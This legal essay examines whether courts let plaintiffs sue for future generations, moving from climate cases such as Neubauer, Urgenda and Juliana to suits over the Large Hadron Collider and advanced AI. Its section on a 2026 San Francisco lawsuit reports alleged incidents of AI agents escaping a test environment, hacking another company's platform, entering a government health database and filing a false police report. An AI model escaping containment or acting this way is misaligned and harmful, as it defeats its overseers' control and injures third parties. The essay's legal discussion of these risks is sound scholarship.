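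Commentators often describe the German case as a victory for future generations. Koistinen lists it among the rulings most receptive to their rights, although she also reports the court's view that unborn people do not hold subjective rights as living people do. The court said explicitly that the complainants were asserting their own rights, not those of people yet to be born. It recognised only an objective duty towards future generations, under Article 20a and the state's duty to protect life and health. The court did not let two environmental associations sue as advocates for nature. The argument about freedom did not help complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, because German restrictions in the 2030s would not apply to them.

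People born in 2090 may well benefit from *Neubauer*. Once a living person shows that a law restricts her freedom, the court also checks whether the law complies with Article 20a, which brings the duty towards the unborn into the case. But she can show this only if the burden will fall within her own lifetime.

### Other courts in Europe and the Americas

Dutch law allows a foundation to sue for the interests of other people, which might include people not yet born. In the *Urgenda* case, the environmental foundation Urgenda asked the court to order the Netherlands to cut its emissions faster. The district court granted an order in 2015 and accepted that the foundation could also act for future generations. The Court of Appeal (2018) and the Supreme Court (2019) upheld the order without deciding whether Urgenda could act for future generations. The appeal judges saw no need to decide this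 because people already living in the Netherlands, especially the young, would suffer from climate change during their own lives.

The European Court of Human Rights was more open to complaints from organisations and stricter with individuals. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), it heard a complaint from an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. It rejected the complaints of four individual women because climate change had not affected them severely enough to make them victims. The judges wanted to avoid lawsuits based only on a general objection to a policy. They also held, as Koistinen notes, that only people now alive have rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. An association can outlast its members and monitor a government for a century, but under this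 ruling it must still represent living people whose lives or health are at risk.

The July 2025 climate opinions of the ICJ and the Inter-American Court were advisory. Such proceedings have no plaintiffs or defendants, so neither court had to decide whether unborn people could be parties to a lawsuit. The ICJ addressed standing only for states. It held that states owe their duties to protect the climate to the international community as a whole, so one state may demand that another comply without showing that it has been harmed itself. A government could rely on this reasoning to act for future generations, if a court had jurisdiction over the other state. The Inter-American Court recognised a right to a healthy climate that protects present and future generations, and encouraged states to adopt broad standing rules for climate cases.

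### The pattern across 83 lawsuits

Nina Koistinen, a doctoral researcher at the University of Eastern Finland, collected climate lawsuits in which the claimants or the court mentioned future generations. Her article covers 83 cases from 24 countries and three international bodies, all with at least one ruling by the end of March 2025. *Litigating for the future*, her summary of the article, gives the number as 80. Claimants invoked the rights of future generations in 30 of the 83 cases, and courts used the language of such rights in 21.

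In 18 cases, the claimants raised future generations but the judges did not mention them. In another 14, the judges mentioned them only when summarising the claimants' arguments. Future generations therefore played no part in the written reasoning in at least 32 cases, 39% of the total. The true number may be higher, since Koistinen could not always obtain the claimants' documents. She suggests that some judges may not regard these claims as serious legal arguments.

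More than a third of the 83 cases come from the United States, where courts have mostly declined to engage with the subject. Many of these cases relied on the public trust doctrine, under which the government holds certain natural resources, traditionally navigable waters, in trust for the public. The doctrine seems well suited to future people because it focuses on the trustee's duties and does not require anyone to identify the beneficiaries. Claimants used it in 26 cases overall, but judges have almost always refused to extend it to the atmosphere.

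Courts in the Global South have been more willing to recognise the rights of future generations. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Colombia expressly recognised the rights of unborn generations in a case about deforestation, and declared the Colombian Amazon a holder of rights. Panama's Supreme Court held in 2023 that future generations' rights to life, health and the environment outweighed economic rights, including those of investors. These rulings go well beyond *Neubauer* on who has rights. But the Colombian claimants were living children and young adults, as in *Oposa*, so the court did not have to let the unborn bring their own case.

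### Whether judges should decide such cases

Many of the American cases failed because judges thought that elected officials should decide climate policy. In *Kanuk v. State of Alaska* (2014), for example, the Supreme Court of Alaska called it "perverse" to deny people standing merely because many others are injured too, but dismissed the case, partly because it wanted the legislature and the executive to set policy first.

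Hurwitz made the fullest case for this view in *Juliana*. He wrote that even if a judge ordered a plan and left its contents to the government, as the plaintiffs had suggested, the judge would still have to decide whether the plan was good enough and supervise it for decades. The plaintiffs' experts proposed a return to 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere as the standard, but they could not say how a court order would achieve it. The Ninth Circuit compared the case with *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to decide challenges to electoral districts drawn for party advantage because it found no workable legal standard. Hurwitz concluded that the plaintiffs should take their case to the government or to the voters.

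Unborn people cannot vote, and most of the *Juliana* plaintiffs were too young to vote when they sued. Staton added that constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities, and that voters cannot reverse a catastrophe after the point of no return. She thought the government should have to prove that a case is unfit for judges, since judges had supervised school desegregation and state prison reform for years.

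European courts have shown that a judge can avoid much of the supervision Hurwitz feared. The Dutch judges ordered a cut in emissions of at least 25% from the 1990 level by the end of 2020 and left the government to choose how to achieve it. The German court found a gap in a statute and told parliament to fill it. Within months, parliament had tightened the 2030 target to 65% and set a 2045 deadline for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions. Both courts, however, had a standard to apply. The German judges had Article 20a, a temperature goal that parliament itself had adopted, and an expert estimate of the budget. The US Constitution does not mention the environment, which makes Hurwitz's objection considerably stronger in a federal court than in Germany.

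In *Held v. Montana*, young plaintiffs relied on their right under the state constitution to "a clean and healthful environment" to overturn a law that stopped regulators from considering climate effects when they reviewed fossil fuel projects. The Montana Supreme Court upheld their victory in 2024. The plaintiffs needed only an order striking down that law, not a plan that a judge would have to supervise.

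The *Lighthiser* plaintiffs argued that their request was just as simple. Our Children's Trust's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026) maintains that they wanted the judges only to decide whether three executive orders were lawful, as courts routinely do. That would be a good argument if they had not also asked the court to reverse staff cuts, restore research grants and change the language on government websites. The Ninth Circuit judges cited those requests when they ruled against the plaintiffs.

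## Applying the idea to dangerous technologies and advanced AI

Climate plaintiffs can show a judge more than a century of temperature records, and in *Neubauer* the German court could calculate how soon Germany would use up its carbon budget. A plaintiff who fears an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escapes human control has no such record, because the catastrophe has never happened. She can allege only a probabilistic injury, meaning a raised chance of future harm.

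### When a raised risk counts as an injury

The most helpful American precedent for such a plaintiff is *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged an EPA rule that let farmers keep using the pesticide methyl bromide. The gas thins the ozone layer, which exposes people to more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The EPA put each person's extra lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer at about 1 in 129,000, while opponents of the suit put it at 1 in 200,000. Because the group had nearly half a million members, the D.C. Circuit inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer because of the rule, and held that this was enough for standing. The group then lost on other grounds.

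The same appeals court soon made the test stricter. In a 2007 case about tyre-pressure warnings in cars, it required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after the increase. The U.S. Supreme Court cast further doubt on the group calculation in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), when it required the Sierra Club to identify a member who would be harmed rather than argue that some of its 700,000 members probably would be.

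*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) is a greater obstacle. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with contacts abroad. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that an objectively reasonable likelihood of harm is not enough. He listed five things that would have to happen first: the government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law rather than another, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting something, and catch a conversation that included a plaintiff. If each step were 80% likely, the chance of all five would be about 33%, but Alito did not estimate probabilities. He objected that the plaintiffs knew nothing about how the government chose its targets,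 so they were guessing at every step.

The *Clapper* test, taken literally, would exclude almost any claim about a catastrophe. But Alito conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and later decisions treat this as an alternative to certainty. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court confirmed that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can support a request for an injunction, though not by itself a claim for damages. These plaintiffs would want an injunction anyway, since nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

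The pesticide calculation is hard to apply to extinction. Skin cancers strike people more or less independently, so with 2.5 expected cases there is a 92% chance that at least one member falls ill. If a technology has a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among half a million members is again 2.5, but the chance that any member dies is still only 1 in 200,000, so the size of the group no longer helps. *Summers* stops being a problem, however, because every member faces the same danger and the group can name any of them. The claim then depends on how large the risk is for one person and whether the judge believes the estimate.

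### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

Plaintiffs have already asked courts to prevent the end of the world. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that CERN, the European physics laboratory, was about to start near Geneva. They feared its collisions would create a black hole or another object that could consume the Earth. Physicists at CERN replied that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them.

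In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), the trial judge ruled on the Large Hadron Collider without addressing the physics. The plaintiffs relied on a law that requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost, which the judge considered too little to make it a major federal action. In 2010, the Ninth Circuit rejected plaintiff Walter Wagner's appeal for lack of standing. It required a "credible threat of harm" and held that he had alleged only possible adverse consequences. He also failed to show causation and redressability, because the US government was only an observer on CERN's council and could not control the collider.

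In February 2010 the German Constitutional Court refused to take up a complaint from a German woman living in Switzerland who wanted it to make her government intervene at CERN. The court held that she had to explain coherently how the experiments could cause a disaster and address the scientific evidence against her, though she did not have to prove that a disaster was likely. General distrust of physics was not enough. The size of the feared harm, the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse her from showing at least a conceivable link between the experiments and that harm. In 2021 the same court accepted the *Neubauer* complainants' argument about future restrictions, which they could support with a carbon budget and a statute.

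The German requirement is sensible, since otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a sufficiently terrible result. It does leave a gap, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety estimate is only as good as the argument behind it, so the true risk also depends on the chance that the argument is wrong:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

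Suppose physicists put the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, so the overall risk is about a hundred times the physicists' estimate. A plaintiff cannot describe a mistake that nobody has found yet, and under the German test the possibility of one does not help her case. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson suggested that judges who cannot check the physics could examine things they do understand, such as whether the experts' careers depend on the project.

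Plaintiffs do better when a government agency controls the dangerous activity. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit blocked a field test of genetically altered bacteria until the National Institutes of Health had properly assessed the environmental risks. The judges did not have to find that the bacteria were dangerous. This route is of little use against private AI developers. No federal statute requires them to get a permit before training a model, so there is usually no agency assessment to challenge.

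### Whose injury is extinction?

Extinction is the worst possible outcome for future generations, but also the one for which they have the weakest claim. If a particle collider or an AI system destroys humanity, the people who would have been born in 2090 never exist, so they suffer no pain and lose nothing they once had. A guardian suing for them would have to argue that never being born is an injury, which no ordinary law of damages recognises. The non-identity problem also arises when a town floods in 2190, but in that case there are at least residents who can complain.

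The most practical reply is that living people can sue over the risk of their own deaths, since extinction would kill everyone now alive too. Death is clearly a concrete injury, and an order that protected these plaintiffs would also protect later generations, without the court having to decide whether future people have rights.

Judge Hurwitz's remark in *Juliana* that the collapse of the republic would injure all citizens equally might still count against a plaintiff who fears extinction. But he was discussing the loss of a political order, whereas she is trying to save her life. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a concrete injury can support standing even if very many people share it, as when a product makes thousands ill. On that reasoning, a risk of death is still personal even if eight billion people share it.

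The second reply is that most technologies that could end humanity could also cause lesser catastrophes, and one of Ekeli's guardians could base the whole case on those. An epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity, for example, would leave survivors, whose descendants would inherit a poorer and perhaps more dangerous world. Because these descendants would exist, a country with such guardians could let one speak for them.

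Neither reply captures longtermists' main reason for caring so much about extinction, which is the loss of all future generations. A judge who counts only living plaintiffs will treat extinction as about ten times as bad as an epidemic that kills a tenth of the population. This matters a great deal if the judge has to weigh the risk against a technology's benefits to people alive today, though it may not matter when plaintiffs simply ask the court to stop something.

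### AI claims in federal court

In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer living in Hawaii, asked for an order keeping OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted comprehensive safety measures. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, where the collider case had also begun, dismissed the suit for lack of standing in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025). The judge emphasised words such as "could", "may" and "potential" in each of Hunt's allegations about jobs, tourism and the Hawaiian language. Applying *Clapper*, she found the alleged harms too speculative. She also found that Hunt had not shown they would affect him differently from other residents, and that his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake.

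Hunt's claim under the public trust doctrine had an additional defect, because the doctrine binds only the state and OpenAI is a private company. The judge therefore did not let him amend that claim. This rules out the legal theory that best suits future people, at least in lawsuits against AI developers.

The judge let the plaintiff rewrite his other claims because he could conceivably plead an imminent and personal injury. He filed an amended complaint and again asked for an order against OpenAI, and on 9 October 2025 the judge told the company to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

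Other federal judges have been just as unreceptive. The Hawaii ruling cites *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a California judge accepted that AI may raise grave concerns for society but told the plaintiffs they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". According to the law blog Inside Class Actions, another California ruling, in the July 2026 privacy case *Thele v. Google*, depended on the difference between what an AI tool could do and what it had done. On that view, only what the tool had done can establish a federal injury.

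### The San Francisco lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a California state court, where Article III does not apply. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* reports that the plaintiffs want two injunctions. One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

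The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
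- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

They also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) has better evidence than Hunt's in one respect, because it cites past events. It begins with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents got out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company's platform. It also alleges unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The objection to "could" and "may" therefore has less force. But the victims were other organisations, and a break-in falls far short of the extinction that the plaintiffs also warn about. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic,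 Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence of control problems credible and the existential claims speculative. He adds that the plaintiffs tend to treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them.

To show the larger danger, the nonprofits quote the defendants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. That is tens of thousands of times the cancer risk in *NRDC*, and CERN's physicists, by contrast, denied that their machine was dangerous. But the cancer figures came from models that experts on both sides could check, whereas Amodei gave a personal judgement about an undefined range of bad outcomes, with no method for a judge to examine. The nonprofits also cite the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, which warned that the whole insurance industry might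 be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies can be liable for misleading statements in such documents, which gives the warning more weight than a casual remark but also encourages companies to list every conceivable risk.

The complaint's opening pages refer to "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet" and to risks to the public, but not to people not yet born. No plaintiff sues on behalf of future generations, and neither Bot Mutiny nor the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (ABC News, 2026) mentions a claim for them.

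California's standing rule helps to explain the omission. Until 2004 anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public, which might have let an organisation sue on behalf of future generations. Voters ended that with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. People who have not yet been born cannot meet that requirement.

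The nonprofits therefore plead a much smaller injury. They claim they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with harms the companies' models could cause. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy, and the court held that this time counted as lost money or property, as long as the association had not spent it on the lawsuit itself. The AI plaintiffs have a reasonable chance of meeting this test if they can document what their staff did before they began preparing the case. They would probably fail in federal court. Under *Clapper*, people cannot create standing by spending money to guard against a speculative harm, and in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organisation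 "cannot spend its way into standing" through research and advocacy.

Oddly, a claim about the survival of humanity thus depends on a nonprofit's lost staff time. This could still help future people, because a plaintiff who gets into court over lost staff time may ask for an order that protects everyone. But the nonprofits decide what to ask for and when to settle, and nobody checks whether their choices suit later generations. As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling.

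### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can avoid most of these difficulties because they enforce state law for the public and generally do not have to show a loss of their own. California's attorney general could ask for the same injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law without having to count anyone's working hours as a loss.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a Florida state court on 1 June, names several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants in a case about the safety of ChatGPT. In September, Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny, which relays a Reuters report. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that after Florida's filing the company had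 paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. If the lawsuit contributed to that pause, it achieved without a ruling what no private plaintiff has.

States also have a better claim than most nonprofits to represent people who do not exist yet. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the U.S. Supreme Court let Georgia sue over fumes from smelters across the border, because a state has its own interest in "all the earth and air within its domain", separate from its citizens' property. The state will presumably still exist in 2090, and it can protect that interest without naming anyone who will live there then. But living voters elect most attorneys general, who may drop a case after the next election or settle it for money the state can spend now.

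### Whether one order could reduce the risk

Hunt lost on redressability as well as injury. OpenAI argued that other companies could go on offering similar systems in Hawaii, and the judge agreed that Hunt had not explained how an order against OpenAI alone would help. The *Juliana* plaintiffs had faced the same problem with other emitters. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* for the idea that partial relief is enough, but the judge distinguished that case, as Judge Hurwitz had in *Juliana*, because Hunt had no procedural right to enforce.

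The San Francisco plaintiffs reduced the problem by suing five developers at once. A California court need not apply the federal redressability requirement, but a judge considering an injunction will still want to know what it would achieve. Its effect depends on how the danger arises. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The combined annual risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Stopping five of them lowers it to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, a large benefit even though the other five continue.

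Suppose instead that the danger comes from a particular capability, and that whoever reaches it first exposes the world to the same risk. Stopping five developers then only postpones the catastrophe until a sixth catches up, and could make it more likely if the sixth is less careful. Carbon dioxide is simpler in this respect, since each tonne one country doesn't emit normally leaves a tonne less in the air, unless someone else emits more in response. President Trump wants rapid AI development to stay ahead of foreign competitors such as China, and an order from a court in San Francisco would not bind developers in China. Delay could still be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer. Judge Staton would have accepted postponement as redress in *Juliana*, but she was writing in dissent.

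A court order requiring all five companies to slow down would expose them to much less antitrust risk than a voluntary agreement. The plaintiffs argue that competition pushes developers towards ever more capable systems, so a company that stops alone loses ground. But companies that agree to stop together risk antitrust suits. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down.

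The judge would then have to enforce the order. A ban is easier to supervise than the national energy plan in *Juliana*, but the judge would need a way to decide whether a new system is "more capable" than an old one. A model might be better at biology and worse at programming, or a change that made it safer might also make it more useful. California courts can decline to hear Unfair Competition Law claims that would require them to make complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. OpenAI made a similar argument in Hawaii, saying that Hunt's case raised a political question. The judge there did not need to rule on that argument, but the San Francisco court may have to.
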